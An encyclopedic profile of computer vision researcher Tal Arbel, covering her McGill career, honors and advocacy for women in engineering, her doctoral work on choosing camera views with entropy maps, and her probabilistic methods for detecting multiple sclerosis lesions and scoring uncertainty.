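# Tal Arbel: career and research in computer vision and medical imaging

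## Education, posts and honors

Tal Arbel is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill University in Montreal. She works on computer vision for medical images, especially brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, and her models attach probabilities to their outputs. She directs McGill's Probabilistic Vision Group (PVG) and Medical Imaging Lab. She holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a multi-year research award under Canada's national AI strategy, at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. She earned all three of her degrees at McGill and joined its faculty in 2001.

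### The basic ideas

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that aims to get computers to work out what an image shows. People often confuse it with image processing. James Clark, a professor in Arbel's department, told The McGill Tribune that image processing improves a picture or changes how it looks, while computer vision is about understanding what is in the scene. Medical image analysis tackles the same problem with pictures from ultrasound, X-ray or magnetic resonance machines.

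Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make a three-dimensional picture of soft tissue inside the body. A computer stores a brain scan as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one small block of tissue. In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks the protective coating around nerve fibers in the brain and spinal cord. This leaves areas of damaged tissue called lesions, many of which show up on MRI. Doctors and drug companies want to know how many lesions a patient has, how large they are, and whether new ones have appeared since the last scan. Measuring their size requires segmentation, which means marking the points of an image that belong to a given structure, such as a lesion.

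The simplest segmentation labels every point yes or no. Some lesions are only a few points across and have blurry edges, so a yes can be very uncertain without showing it. A probabilistic model gives each possible answer a probability. Suppose it gives one point a 95% chance of being lesion and the next point 55%. A yes-or-no system would mark both the same way, but a radiologist would probably want a second look at the 55% one.

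Most of Arbel's recent models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. Researchers train the network on many examples with known answers, using a procedure that adjusts the weights slightly until the outputs come close to those answers. "Deep learning" means doing this with many layers. Nobody writes down a rule for what a lesion looks like, so it can be hard to tell why a network gave its answer, or how far to trust it.

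### From McGill student to McGill professor

Arbel earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering in 1992, then a master's in 1995 and a doctorate in 2000, both in electrical and computer engineering, according to *Tal Arbel*, a short McGill University interview from her years as an associate professor. Her thesis, on how a machine should pick its next view of an object, won the D.W. Ambridge Prize, McGill's award for the best dissertation in the physical sciences and engineering.

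Arbel, whose thesis was not about medicine, turned to medical applications during a postdoctoral fellowship at the Montreal Neurological Institute, a research institute and hospital at McGill. In *Tal Arbel*, a November 2017 profile in the McGill Reporter, she recalled starting to realize there that computer vision could make concrete advances in neurology and neurosurgery. She became a research associate at McGill in 2000 and an assistant professor in 2001.

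She was still an associate professor when McGill won a training grant in 2012, and the 2017 profile gives her title as full professor, so she was promoted sometime between those dates. Some biographical accounts add that she was the first woman to reach that rank in electrical engineering at McGill. That may well be right, but the 2017 profile doesn't mention it, even though it is largely about being a woman in the field.

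Much of her early funding came from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), the federal agency that funds university research in those fields. CREATE-MIA's *Professor Tal Arbel*, another undated profile, lists an NSERC University Faculty Award and a Discovery Grant with an accelerator supplement. According to the profile, her ties with two companies, NeuroRx Research and Elekta, gave her students access to large image databases from clinical trials and to people trained to read them. This access probably mattered more to the research than any single grant, because a lab that works on lesions needs scans on which experts have already marked the lesions, and few university groups could pay for thousands of those themselves.

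The Probabilistic Vision Group at McGill University dates from 2001, Arbel's first year as a professor. The group says it works on probabilistic machine learning for neurology and neurosurgery, and that its algorithms have played a part in the trials of most new multiple sclerosis drugs. It belongs to McGill's Centre for Intelligent Machines, where faculty and students from computer science, electrical and computer engineering, and mechanical engineering work on subjects such as robotics, vision and control systems.

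Arbel's lab is mid-sized, with thirteen members besides Arbel, most of them graduate students, and close to forty alumni listed in McGill University's *People*, the group's undated roster. Alumni Colm Elliott and Zahra Karimaghaloo went to NeuroRx, and Andrew Doyle went to Elekta. Others work at Google and Microsoft, and several became professors, including Matt Toews and Cathy Laporte at the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS), an engineering school in Montreal.

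According to *Professor Tal Arbel*, her current McGill University faculty profile, Arbel became an associate member of the Goodman Cancer Institute (still called the Goodman Cancer Research Centre, its older name, in some biographies) in 2019 and of the School of Computer Science in 2025. She has belonged to the International Laboratory on Learning Systems since 2022. Her collaborators now include people at Stanford, Google Research and Meta, and her lab's subjects now include cancer as well as neurological disease.

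### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair and Mila

Mila is one of Canada's three national AI institutes, along with Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. It brings together researchers from several universities, chiefly McGill and the Université de Montréal, and in 2019 it had more than 350 scientists, according to McGill Reporter's *Nine McGill researchers selected in newest round of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*.

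The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs the chairs program to attract AI researchers to Canada and keep them there. In *Canada’s top international AI talent grows to 80*, Davidson (2019) explains that the three institutes nominate candidates, international reviewers assess them, and each chair brings five years of funding. Arbel was one of 34 new chairs in that round. CIFAR classed her and twelve others as "retained" rather than "recruited", meaning they had chosen to remain in Canada. The program has since grown to 143 chairs (CIFAR, 2026).

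McGill University's *Awards* values her first term at $500,000 over five years. Half is a salary award, and the other half provides $50,000 a year for research, of which $10,000 covers relief from teaching one course.

CIFAR's *Tal Arbel* lists her appointment to the chair in 2020 and a renewal in 2025, while her McGill profile lists 2019 to 2024 and then 2025 to 2029. The starting dates differ because CIFAR announced the chair on December 9, 2019, but the term ran from January 1, 2020 to January 1, 2025, so 2020 is the better starting date. The end date of 2029 is less certain because The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that existing chairs had funding until at least March 2027 and that renewing the awards after that depended on an extension of the program.

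Mila's page *Tal Arbel* lists her as a "core academic member" at the top but as an associate member in the biography below. She was an associate member when she took up the chair in 2020, and her McGill profile dates her core membership from 2024. The biography is most likely out of date.

### A journal, a training program and teaching

In 2020 Arbel and several colleagues started a journal, *Machine Learning for Biomedical Imaging* (MELBA). She was a program chair of that year's Medical Imaging with Deep Learning conference (MIDL), and she described the plan for the journal in an interview for RSIP Vision's *MIDL Vision 2020* (2020). MELBA would be open access and "almost free", with the aim of bridging machine learning and biomedical imaging without excluding people who could not pay high fees. It is an overlay journal, which means that its papers are hosted on the public preprint server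 arXiv and the journal provides peer review and selection. Authors can post their results immediately and go through review afterwards. According to MELBA's *Mission Statement*, authors hold the copyright to their work, and the journal encourages them to share code and data.

Arbel co-founded the journal MELBA, but sources differ on whether she is its editor-in-chief or its executive editor. The RSIP Vision interviewer addressed her as editor-in-chief at the launch, and Mila's biography has the same title. MELBA's undated *Editorial Board* page also lists her as editor-in-chief, with Julia Schnabel, Mert Sabuncu, William Wells and Marc Niethammer as executive editors. Her McGill profile, which is more recent, lists her as "Executive Editor" from 2020 to the present. That can't be right for the whole period, since she began as editor-in-chief. She may have changed roles since then, or "Executive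 Editor" may be a loose description.

Arbel also helped to build a training program, CREATE-MIA (the Collaborative Research and Training Experience program in Medical Image Analysis). She and the computer scientist Kaleem Siddiqi had noticed that their colleagues and graduates at McGill kept joining or founding medical imaging companies in Montreal, and that those companies kept returning to the university to hire. According to Bowness in *Sharpening the big picture*, the two of them and their colleagues wrote a proposal to formalize this exchange, and NSERC gave them $1.65 million over six years. The proposal brought together seven researchers from McGill, the Université de Sherbrooke and ÉTS with seven industrial partners from the Montreal area.

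The plan was for 20 to 25 students a year to go through the program, taking courses outside their own departments, in subjects as different as computer science and neurosurgery, and getting experience in industry. Arbel told Bowness that students liked the work because it could help develop drugs for particular diseases, and that "being of service to society is very exciting to them." One of her doctoral students, Dante De Nigris Moreno, had a more practical reason. He wanted to make software that surgeons would use in the operating room, and companies were trying to solve the same problem.

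Siddiqi led the program, although Arbel sometimes gets the credit for the grant. McGill University's *CREATE grant helps build on leadership in medical imaging* (2012) names Siddiqi as the program's leader. He was still its director in March 2018, when CREATE-MIA (2018) listed him as giving a history of the program at an event and Arbel as presenting its successes. Arbel helped conceive the program and was one of its main faculty members.

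Arbel regularly helps run the large conferences in computer vision (CVPR and ICCV) and medical imaging (MICCAI and MIDL). MIDL 2020 made its reviews public, which was new for a medical imaging conference. She reported that reviewers liked the change and that authors wrote very long rebuttals. She gave a keynote at MIDL in Salt Lake City in July 2025.

By 2017 Arbel was teaching undergraduate courses of up to 150 students, mostly in computer engineering. She created McGill's undergraduate course Introduction to Computer Vision and redesigned a graduate course, Statistical Methods in Computer Vision.

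### Honors

In 2019 Arbel received the Christophe Pierre Award for Research Excellence, an internal McGill prize for academic staff in the Faculty of Engineering. McGill University's *Recognizing Research Excellence* describes it as a certificate and a sum of money that the winner may take as salary or spend on research and teaching. Arbel won the main award, not the faculty's separate early-career version, and was the only winner that year.

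The Canadian Academy of Engineering elected her a fellow in May 2024. Existing members nominate and elect new ones, and five of the 53 people in that year's group came from McGill, according to McGill Reporter's *Five McGill faculty members inducted into the Canadian Academy of Engineering*. The Canadian Academy of Engineering (2024) credited her first for her advocacy for women in science and engineering, and then for research that led to "concrete improvements in patient care", with image analysis for multiple sclerosis trials as the example.

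### Her argument about women in engineering

Arbel has made that case in public for years, drawing on her own experience. When people find out what she does, they tell her she doesn't look like an engineer, and in 2017 she was one of the few women in her department and at the Centre for Intelligent Machines.

Arbel told McGill Reporter that the shortage of women in engineering stems partly from a lack of information. Most engineers she knows have a relative who is an engineer, which suggests to her that people outside such families have little idea of what the work involves or how many careers it opens up. Young women have told her that they would have studied engineering had they known that a career like hers existed. She also described a vicious cycle in which people assume engineering suits men better because most engineers are men, so they do not steer girls who are good at math and science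 toward it, and most engineers continue to be men. Women who want an academic career also find few role models and mentors, and unconscious bias persists.

She proposes outreach and information sessions about engineering and academic careers in high school or earlier, and more visibility for women already in those careers. In the McGill University interview, she also argued that having more women in engineering would benefit others, because the world is short of skilled engineers and women bring their own perspectives to design, which in her view leads to more competitive products.

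She bases all of this on what she has seen and heard, and offers no figures. Her point about relatives is the most interesting because it could be checked. If she is right, daughters of engineers should be much more likely than other women to take engineering courses. Her remedies fit the first half of her diagnosis better than the second. A school visit can tell a girl that the career exists, and a visible role model can weaken a stereotype, but neither does much about bias among the people who hire and promote professors. She offered no specific proposal for that in either interview.

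## Doctoral research: choosing the next camera view

From 1994 to 2000 Arbel worked on object recognition with Frank Ferrie, who supervised her master's degree and doctorate at McGill. They had to deal with the fact that different objects can look the same from one side. For example, a mug with its handle turned away can look like a can. The picture lacks the information to tell them apart, so better processing doesn't help. A camera on a robot arm can move and look again, but then the problem is choosing where to look.

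Arbel's doctoral thesis, *Active Object Recognition Conditioned by Probabilistic Evidence and Entropy Maps* (1999), starts with an example in which a laser scanner measured one object from two positions. A computer compared each scan with models of a pencil sharpener, a clock and a doll. In the scan from one position, one model was clearly the most likely match, but in the other, all three were equally likely. Most recognition programs of the time would still have returned a single name. Arbel wanted a probability for every object in the database, so that the person or system controlling the camera could decide whether to stop or keep looking.

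### From votes to probabilities

In the first version, presented in *Informative Views and Sequential Recognition*, Arbel and Ferrie (1995) gave each known object a score from each view, counted every score above a threshold as one vote, and picked the object with the most votes. In one test, they measured a square block from nine angles, with a rounded block as the only alternative. The square block won by six votes to one, and three of the angles produced no votes.

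They used votes because scores from different views had no common scale. A score of 500 might be the highest possible from one angle, and 50 the highest possible from another. But votes don't record the strength of the evidence, so a nearly conclusive view counts no more than one that barely passes the threshold. Voting also requires someone to choose that threshold.

The thesis replaces votes with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of new data. (Arbel thanks a labmate, Franco Callari, for having "turned me into a Bayesian.") For an object Oᵢ and a measurement d, the rule is:

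p(Oᵢ | d) = p(d | Oᵢ) p(Oᵢ) / Σⱼ p(d | Oⱼ) p(Oⱼ)

Here p(Oᵢ) is the prior, the probability of the object before the measurement, and p(Oᵢ | d) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The likelihood, p(d | Oᵢ), measures how well the measurement fits that object. To get the likelihoods during training, Arbel measured each object from many sides, reduced each measurement to a short list of numbers, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each object's lists. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one, which puts different views on a common scale that the votes had lacked.

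She derived this formula using a theory that Tarantola had developed in geophysics, where scientists infer what lies underground from measurements at the surface. In her setting, the theory reduces to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but she preferred its procedure because it requires the researcher to write down every source of uncertainty before combining them.

The posterior from each view becomes the prior for the next, so the computer carries forward only one probability per object and never has to align old images with new ones.

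In an invented example, three objects start out equally likely, and each of two views gives them likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After the first view, their probabilities are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After the second, the computer multiplies these probabilities by the new likelihoods, getting 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and divides each product by their sum, 0.46.

| | Object A | Object B | Object C | Entropy (bits) |
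|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any view | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| After one view | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| After two views | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The last column is entropy, a number that measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. Arbel later used the same quantity to measure uncertainty about lesions.

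Multiplying likelihoods like this assumes that the views are independent of each other once the object is fixed. Arbel rightly calls this assumption "rather strong". If the second view in the example were the first one photographed again, the rise from 0.60 to 0.78 would be unjustified. She accepts the assumption because it keeps the amount of computation low, and she judges from her results that real views don't violate it badly.

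### Entropy maps

Updating works with any sequence of views, including a random one. To choose views well, Arbel had the computer prepare a map for each object in advance. The map divided an imaginary sphere around the object into tiles, each representing a camera position. The computer ran its recognition procedure on the training images from each tile and stored the entropy of the result. Low entropy meant that the object was easy to identify from that view.

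The maps mostly agree with common sense. A glue bottle is harder to recognize face-on than from the side. A toy dinosaur gave an entropy of 0.24 from its best viewing position and 0.72 from a bad one, where the probabilities were split between the dinosaur and a toy tiger. The ridge along the dinosaur's back seems to have distinguished the two.

A camera that slightly misses its target may land on a neighboring tile, so a low value on one tile doesn't make it a safe target. Arbel smoothed each map so that confident wrong answers on neighboring tiles made a position's value worse. The safest targets were in the middle of large areas of good tiles.

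During recognition, the computer takes a view, updates the probabilities and retrieves the map of the most probable object. It estimates the camera's position on that map by finding the most similar stored image. Then it moves the camera to the best tile and repeats until the entropy of the probabilities is very low. Arbel reasons that if the most probable object is the wrong one, the move is on average no worse than a random step, and the new view still adds evidence.

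In *Entropy-based Gaze Planning* (1999), Arbel and Ferrie proposed this for a moving observer that has to recognize landmarks. They also presented it at that year's International Conference on Computer Vision, in *Viewpoint Selection by Navigation Through Entropy Maps*.

Other researchers, including Callari and Ferrie, had already used entropy to choose views, but they calculated it while the camera was moving. Preparing the maps beforehand saves time at that stage. It also keeps the camera from getting stuck when the program has assigned a high probability to the wrong object. Entropy may then have to rise before it can fall, so a method that always looks for a nearby drop will leave the camera where it is.

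The drawback of a prepared map is that it doesn't reflect what earlier views have ruled out. Its best view is the one with the lowest stored entropy against the whole database, used as a substitute for the view that would lower the current entropy most. If only the tiger and the dinosaur are still possible, a different view may separate them better. Arbel considered storing maps for every pair and triple of objects but rejected the idea because the number grows too fast. With 25 objects, there are 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. Later work by Denzler (2002) accounted for the changing probabilities directly, treating the choice of views as a sequence of decisions.

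### Laser scans of a toy and a clock

The first experiments used a laser rangefinder mounted on a robot arm to measure distances to points on an object's surface. Software split each scan into parts and fitted each part with a superellipsoid, a simple solid whose shape can range from a ball to a box. The database held the six parts of a potato-head toy and the six parts of an alarm clock, plus six single objects, such as a lemon and a block, included to make the task harder.

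In a comparison of ten runs, Bayesian updating reached the right answer 60% of the time and took 1.87 views on average. The older voting method was right 38% of the time and took 3.34 views. Other voting thresholds Arbel tried gave between 30% and 45%. Sixty percent is not high, but the parts hid one another, and a single scan often captured very little of the part in question.

In another test, updating misidentified two of the twelve parts. It matched the toy's right ear to a bell of the alarm clock, which had nearly the same shape, and the back of the clock to the block. The back was so deeply embedded in the clock that each scan exposed only a little of it, and the fitted shape usually came out square. When most views lead to the same error, gathering more of them only raises the probability of the wrong answer.

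### Filming 25 household objects

The second set of experiments used optical flow, the pattern of apparent motion across an image when the camera or the object moves. Under the conditions Arbel set, nearer surfaces move faster across the image, so the speeds roughly indicate an object's shape. These speeds also depend less on lighting and background than brightness does. Other researchers had used flow to recognize gestures and facial expressions, but as far as Arbel knew, nobody had used it to recognize objects.

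A camera on a robot arm filmed 25 household items, including a mug, a bread roll, cleaning products and toy animals. It moved in short arcs at positions all around each object, and software turned every three frames into one small flow image. Training used 92 of these images per object, each reduced to 20 numbers.

Arbel then tested each object on 100 random paths, using camera positions and directions that were not in the training set. With updating, most objects reached perfect or nearly perfect recognition after a few views, even where the answers from single views had changed from one object to another. The toy fish took nine views to recognize in one run because the early views matched the tiger better. Recognition was poor for the toy hamburger because its measurements fell almost entirely within the range of those for a toilet cleaner called Duck.

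She also had a person wave a toy panda in front of the camera. In one trial, the program identified the panda after a single view. In a harder trial, it gave high probabilities to two wrong objects during the first ten views, after which the panda remained the most probable. Low entropy is therefore a risky signal to stop taking views, because the probabilities can be concentrated on the wrong object.

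### Entropy maps against random movement

In one live trial of the maps, the camera started from an ambiguous view of a wooden fish and moved once, to the fish's best view, where the program identified it. Such trials were slow because the robot arm moved slowly and someone had to turn the object over whenever the program selected a view of its underside. For a large comparison, Arbel stored 744 flow images of each object, 18,600 in all, and simulated camera moves by having the program select among them. The stored set included the training images, so the success rates might well have been lower on entirely new images. Arbel points out that including them didn't guarantee success, since the program misidentified some of its own training images.

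She ran the test in two ways, 100 times per object. In the first, the program had the object's pose, meaning its orientation relative to the camera, and therefore its own exact position on the map. It got 80% to 100% of runs right, depending on the object. In the second, it had to estimate the pose from the most similar stored image, and it got 70% to 100% right. The pose estimates were off by 49° on average.

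Both tests used the same maps and updating, so the drop comes from errors in locating the camera on the map. A working robot would also have to estimate pose, so the second range is the better guide to performance in practice.

Random movement from the same starting points also did quite well, though the maps did better for most objects. The high rates therefore owe much to Bayesian updating. The maps made a bigger difference when the program started from an ambiguous view. When the pose was known, they led to the right answer every time, usually in about two steps. But those runs included only starts where the program already rated the right object most likely, so they don't measure how well the method recovers from a wrong guess.

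When the program had to estimate the object's pose and started from an ambiguous view, the maps beat random movement for 15 objects, tied for 6 and did slightly worse for 3. With the maps, it identified the hamburger correctly in only 53% of runs, against 60% with random movement. The average pose error for the hamburger was over 75°, and more than a third of its views led to a confident but wrong identification. In one run with the glue bottle, the same pose error kept sending the camera back to an ambiguous view, and the program needed 95 steps. Random movement had an advantage in this situation because Arbel didn't let it visit the same place twice.

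### A supermarket checkout, and the limits of the method

In 2000, Arbel and Ferrie used the maps to guide a person instead of a robot. Their paper *Interactive Visual Dialog* describes a hypothetical supermarket checkout without bar codes. The operator sweeps an item past a fixed camera, and a screen shows the most likely objects, each in the position that would best confirm it. The operator finds the right one and moves the item into the position shown. In one demonstration, the program first ranked a toy squirrel above the correct item, a bottle of Drano, then identified the Drano after a second sweep. Identifying a teddy bear took several more views when the operator got no guidance. It's a neat use of the maps, but an operator who can pick the item out of three pictures has already recognized it and could identify it by pressing a button.

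A shop would also need to tell one brand from another. In the thesis, Arbel showed the program a tube of Crest toothpaste, which was not in the database, and the program identified it as the Colgate tube in 80 of 100 trials. It identified a new mug as the mug in the database in 60. She counted these results as successes because they show that the method can generalize to objects of similar shape. But the program must divide all of its probability among the objects in its database, so it cannot report that an object is not there. And because flow mostly reflects shape, two products in boxes of the same shape would be very hard to tell apart.

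The flow experiments also dealt with only one object at a time, at roughly the same distance from the camera as in training, and the training camera always stayed upright. Arbel worked out formulas for detecting an object among several in a scene but didn't test them in her navigation experiments.

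## Detecting multiple sclerosis lesions and measuring uncertainty

During her postdoctoral fellowship at the Montreal Neurological Institute, Arbel moved from studying household objects to studying brain scans. Multiple sclerosis (MS) lesions have no fixed shape, and a program can't move the camera to get a better view of them. She has worked on MS lesions for years with Douglas Arnold and Louis Collins, two researchers from the institute.

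Arnold is a neurologist who helped develop ocrelizumab, a drug for progressive MS. In 2002 he founded NeuroRx Research, the Montreal company that analyzes brain scans for drug trials. Collins, an imaging scientist, works on making scans from different sources comparable. In a project that began in 2017, Arnold set out the medical problem, Collins was responsible for putting tens of thousands of scans into a consistent form, and Arbel's group developed the AI methods, according to McGill University's *AI key to finding MS biomarkers*.

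Doina Precup, a McGill computer scientist, added expertise in machine learning. All four co-wrote *Adapted MRF Segmentation of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions Using Local Contextual Information* (Subbanna, Francis and colleagues, 2011), a paper on outlining lesions. Arbel and Arnold still work together. The Progressive MS Alliance (2025) is giving them €675,000 over two years for a project on predicting disability and response to treatment.

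### Why drug trials count lesions

MS often worsens too slowly for a drug trial to measure. Arnold told McGill University that in a two-year trial for progressive MS, perhaps fewer than one patient in five gets worse. *The role of AI for MRI-analysis in multiple sclerosis* (2025), a review that Arbel and Arnold wrote with Falet, Nobile and others, reports that MRI detects disease activity that symptoms don't reveal and that new or growing lesions tend to accompany relapses. A trial can therefore count lesions to see whether a drug is suppressing inflammation. Lesion counts are much worse at predicting long-term disability, which no known feature of a scan predicts well.

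Trials often count T2 lesions, which appear as bright spots on a common type of MRI and include both old and new damage. They also count gadolinium-enhancing lesions, which brighten when gadolinium, a contrast agent, leaks into the brain where inflammation has opened the barrier between blood and tissue. These lesions usually stay bright for less than six months, so they show where the disease is active now.

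Small lesions are easy to confuse with random noise and with blood vessels, which also brighten with gadolinium. Experts also disagree about where to draw a lesion's blurry edge. Missing a three-voxel lesion changes a lesion count as much as missing a huge one.

### The 2013 method for active lesions

In *Adaptive Voxel, Texture and Temporal Conditional Random Fields* (2013), Karimaghaloo, Rivaz and colleagues, including Arbel, Arnold and Collins, worked on gadolinium-enhancing lesions. A conditional random field is a probabilistic model that labels all the points of an image together, so each point's label affects those of its neighbors.

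Their program first examined points singly, in pairs and in triplets. The researchers tuned this step to catch nearly every lesion, which produced many false alarms. The program then grouped the marked points into candidate lesions, measured the texture in a small box around each one, and compared it with a stored collection of true and false detections. The share of true detections among the closest matches gave the probability that the candidate was a lesion. Measuring texture takes a lot of computation, but only a few candidates were left by this stage.

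If a patient had another scan from at least six months earlier or later, the program also compared the same spot in both scans. A blood vessel looks much the same in both, while an active lesion has usually appeared or faded.

The group trained the program on 1,760 scans from 160 medical centers and tested it on 120 scans from a separate trial. The program found 93% of the lesions with or without the second scan, but adding that scan raised the share of detections that were real from 70% to 75% and reduced false detections from 0.77 to 0.60 per scan. An earlier method from the same group had found 86% of the lesions.

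The test scans contained 231 lesions, or about two per scan, so even 0.60 false detections per scan would distort a count unless a person checked the results. Most errors involved tiny regions. In the version without a second scan, only 37% of detections no larger than five points were real. The program made no errors on regions larger than fifty points.

### A neural network with dropout left on

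By 2018 neural networks had overtaken older methods at outlining large lesions and tumors, but nobody had shown that they were better at finding small lesions. Their results also usually came without any measure of how reliable they were. In *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection*, Nair, Precup, Arnold and Arbel (2018) worked on measuring this uncertainty, hoping it would also help networks detect small lesions. A journal version followed in 2020.

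Their network takes several types of MRI of the same brain and passes small three-dimensional filters over them, layer by layer. Shortcuts add the output of early layers to later ones, which helps preserve fine detail. For each point, the network returns the probability that it belongs to a lesion.

The uncertainty estimates come mainly from dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same scan through the network many times, with different units off each time. Nair and colleagues used ten runs. The average of the outputs is the final answer, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is.

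There is a Bayesian argument for doing this. Ideally, one would calculate p(W | X, Y), the probability of every possible set of network weights W given the training scans X and their labels Y, and then average the predictions over all of them. That is far too much computation for a large network. A cheaper option is to find the simpler distribution q(W) that comes closest to it:

q*(W) = arg min KL(q(W) ‖ p(W | X, Y))

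KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that ordinary training with dropout amounts to solving this problem for one family of distributions. Each run with random units turned off then uses weights drawn from q(W). The uncertainty estimates are only as good as that family's best approximation of the true distribution, and the argument doesn't guarantee a close match.

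### Four measures of uncertainty

Nair and colleagues compared four measures. In the formulas below, pₜ is the lesion probability for one point on run t, T is the number of runs, and p̄ is the average probability.

- **Prediction variance.** The network learns to output a variance V for each point along with its raw score F. During training, the program adds random noise of that variance before turning the score into a probability: p = sigmoid(F + noise), where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At a confusing point, more noise softens the penalty for a confident mistake, while at an easy point it only does harm. The network can therefore learn V without anyone labeling the uncertainty.
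- **Sample variance.** This is the ordinary variance of the answers across runs: (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)².
- **Predictive entropy.** This is the entropy of the average answer, the quantity that Arbel's thesis used to choose camera views: H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄).
- **Mutual information.** This is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the single runs: H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ).

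To see how the last two differ, suppose points A and B both have an average probability of 0.5, but the values averaged are different.

| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on each run | 0.50 every time | 0.99 on half, 0.01 on half |
| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sample variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy of single runs (bits) | 1.00 | 0.08 |
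| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.92 |

Predictive entropy is the same at points A and B. At point A, every version of the network gives a lesion probability near 50%, as might happen on the blurred edge of a lesion. More training scans probably wouldn't help, because the image itself is ambiguous. At point B, each version gives a probability near 0% or 100%, but the versions disagree about which. This suggests that the training data weren't enough to determine the answer, and that more scans like this one might help. Researchers call uncertainty in the data aleatoric and uncertainty about the model epistemic.

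On real scans, entropy and mutual information were high around the borders of lesions, while sample variance was very small even there. Prediction variance was high along all kinds of boundaries, including the normal one between gray and white matter.

### From points to whole lesions

Doctors count lesions, so Nair and colleagues had to turn the uncertainty of points into the uncertainty of a lesion. They added up the logarithms:

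U(lesion) = Σᵢ log U(i)

where U(i) is the uncertainty at point i. They then rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. The sum assumes that neighboring points are independent once they belong to the same lesion, much as Arbel's thesis assumed that different views of an object were independent. The assumption looks weaker here, since neighboring points in a scan share the same noise and blur.

Summing the logarithms also makes the total depend heavily on lesion size. If every point in two lesions has an entropy of 0.1, whose natural logarithm is about −2.3, a lesion of 5 points gets a total of −11.5 and one of 50 points gets −115. The larger lesion is rated as far more certain even though its individual points are no more certain. Nair and colleagues interpret this as evidence adding up inside a large lesion, which is reasonable up to a point, but the total still partly measures size.

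All four measures ranked the lesions in nearly the same order. Nair and colleagues suggest that this is because the measures add no information beyond what is in the dropout runs. Another reason may be that lesion size strongly affects all four totals.

### What happened when they set uncertain lesions aside

The data came from a clinical trial with 1,064 patients who had relapsing-remitting MS, the form in which attacks alternate with recovery. Patients had yearly scans over two years. The group used 2,182 scans for training, 251 for adjusting the method and 251 for the final test. Experts produced the reference labels by correcting the output of an automatic program.

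The program kept a detection only if its probability was high enough and its uncertainty low enough. Removing just the most uncertain 2% of lesions reduced both false detections and misses among the rest. This held for all four measures and at every probability threshold.

The gain came from small lesions of 3 to 10 points, which made up 40% of all lesions and accounted for most of the errors. Results got slightly worse for lesions above 10 points, because the network made so few mistakes on them that the filter mostly removed correct detections. The improvement among small lesions suggests that the measures capture something besides size, though size may still explain part of it, since the largest lesions in this group are about three times the size of the smallest.

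These figures describe only the lesions that remain after the program excludes others. Someone still has to check the excluded ones, because some are real. The method is best thought of as a way to direct an expert's attention, and its value depends on how much checking it saves.

### Scoring uncertainty in the QU-BraTS challenge

A program could do very well on its remaining answers by marking nearly everything as uncertain, which would save the expert no work. In *QU-BraTS*, Mehta, Filos and colleagues (2021) proposed a score that accounts for this, and they used it in the 2020 edition of BraTS, a long-running competition in outlining brain tumors on MRI. Arbel was one of three senior authors, along with Gal, the co-inventor of Monte Carlo dropout.

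Each team submitted a tumor outline and an uncertainty from 0 to 100 for every point. The organizers removed all points at or above some threshold and calculated the Dice score on the rest. Dice measures the overlap between the program's outline and the expert's, with 1 for a perfect match. They repeated this at several thresholds and also recorded what share of the correct tumor points and correct healthy points had gone. The final score was:

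score = [A + (1 − B) + (1 − C)] / 3

A is the area under the curve of Dice scores across the thresholds. B is the same area for the share of correct tumor points removed, and C for the share of correct healthy points removed. A rises when a team marks a wrong answer as uncertain, but marking a right answer as uncertain raises B or C, which lowers the score. A simple penalty on the number of removed points would have discouraged teams from flagging wrong answers as well as right ones.

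Mehta and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with two scans. At a strict threshold, Dice rose from 0.94 to 0.97 on the first and from 0.92 to 0.975 on the second. The second scan looks better, but it lost 25% of its correct tumor points, compared with 10% for the first.

Fourteen teams took part, and the organizers ranked them using data from 166 patients. Good outlines didn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates. A team that ranked 13th in outlining tied for second in uncertainty. Another team would have tied for second if only Dice had counted, but it came seventh under the full score because it marked all the healthy tissue as uncertain.

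The winning entry exposed a weakness in the score. Its developers scored higher when they marked every point labeled tumor as certain and expressed doubt only about healthy tissue, so their program never flagged false tumor detections as uncertain, including some inside the brain's fluid-filled cavities. Mehta and colleagues call this a problem for real use. Tumors are small, so flagging even a few correct tumor points removes a large share of them, and the score probably penalized that too heavily.

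### Monte Carlo dropout today

The lesion study and the challenge tested networks from 2018 to 2020, so their error rates may not reflect current networks. Their broader findings about uncertainty have held up better. Mehta and colleagues compared dropout with several alternatives, including deep ensembles (groups of separately trained networks), and found that no method was clearly best.

Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with a newer network in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), published in MELBA, the journal Arbel co-founded. Their network outlines a brain tumor and predicts its grade and two genetic features. They trained it on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236. Dropout, deep ensembles and a combination of the two were about equally useful for spotting errors, and none was best on every task. Dropout remains attractive because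 it takes less computation than an ensemble, which requires training several networks. It was also the most common method in a 2024 review of 218 papers that they cite.

They found that calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency, depended on how many units dropout switched off, and that moderate rates worked best. Users therefore have to tune the dropout rate and can't assume that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

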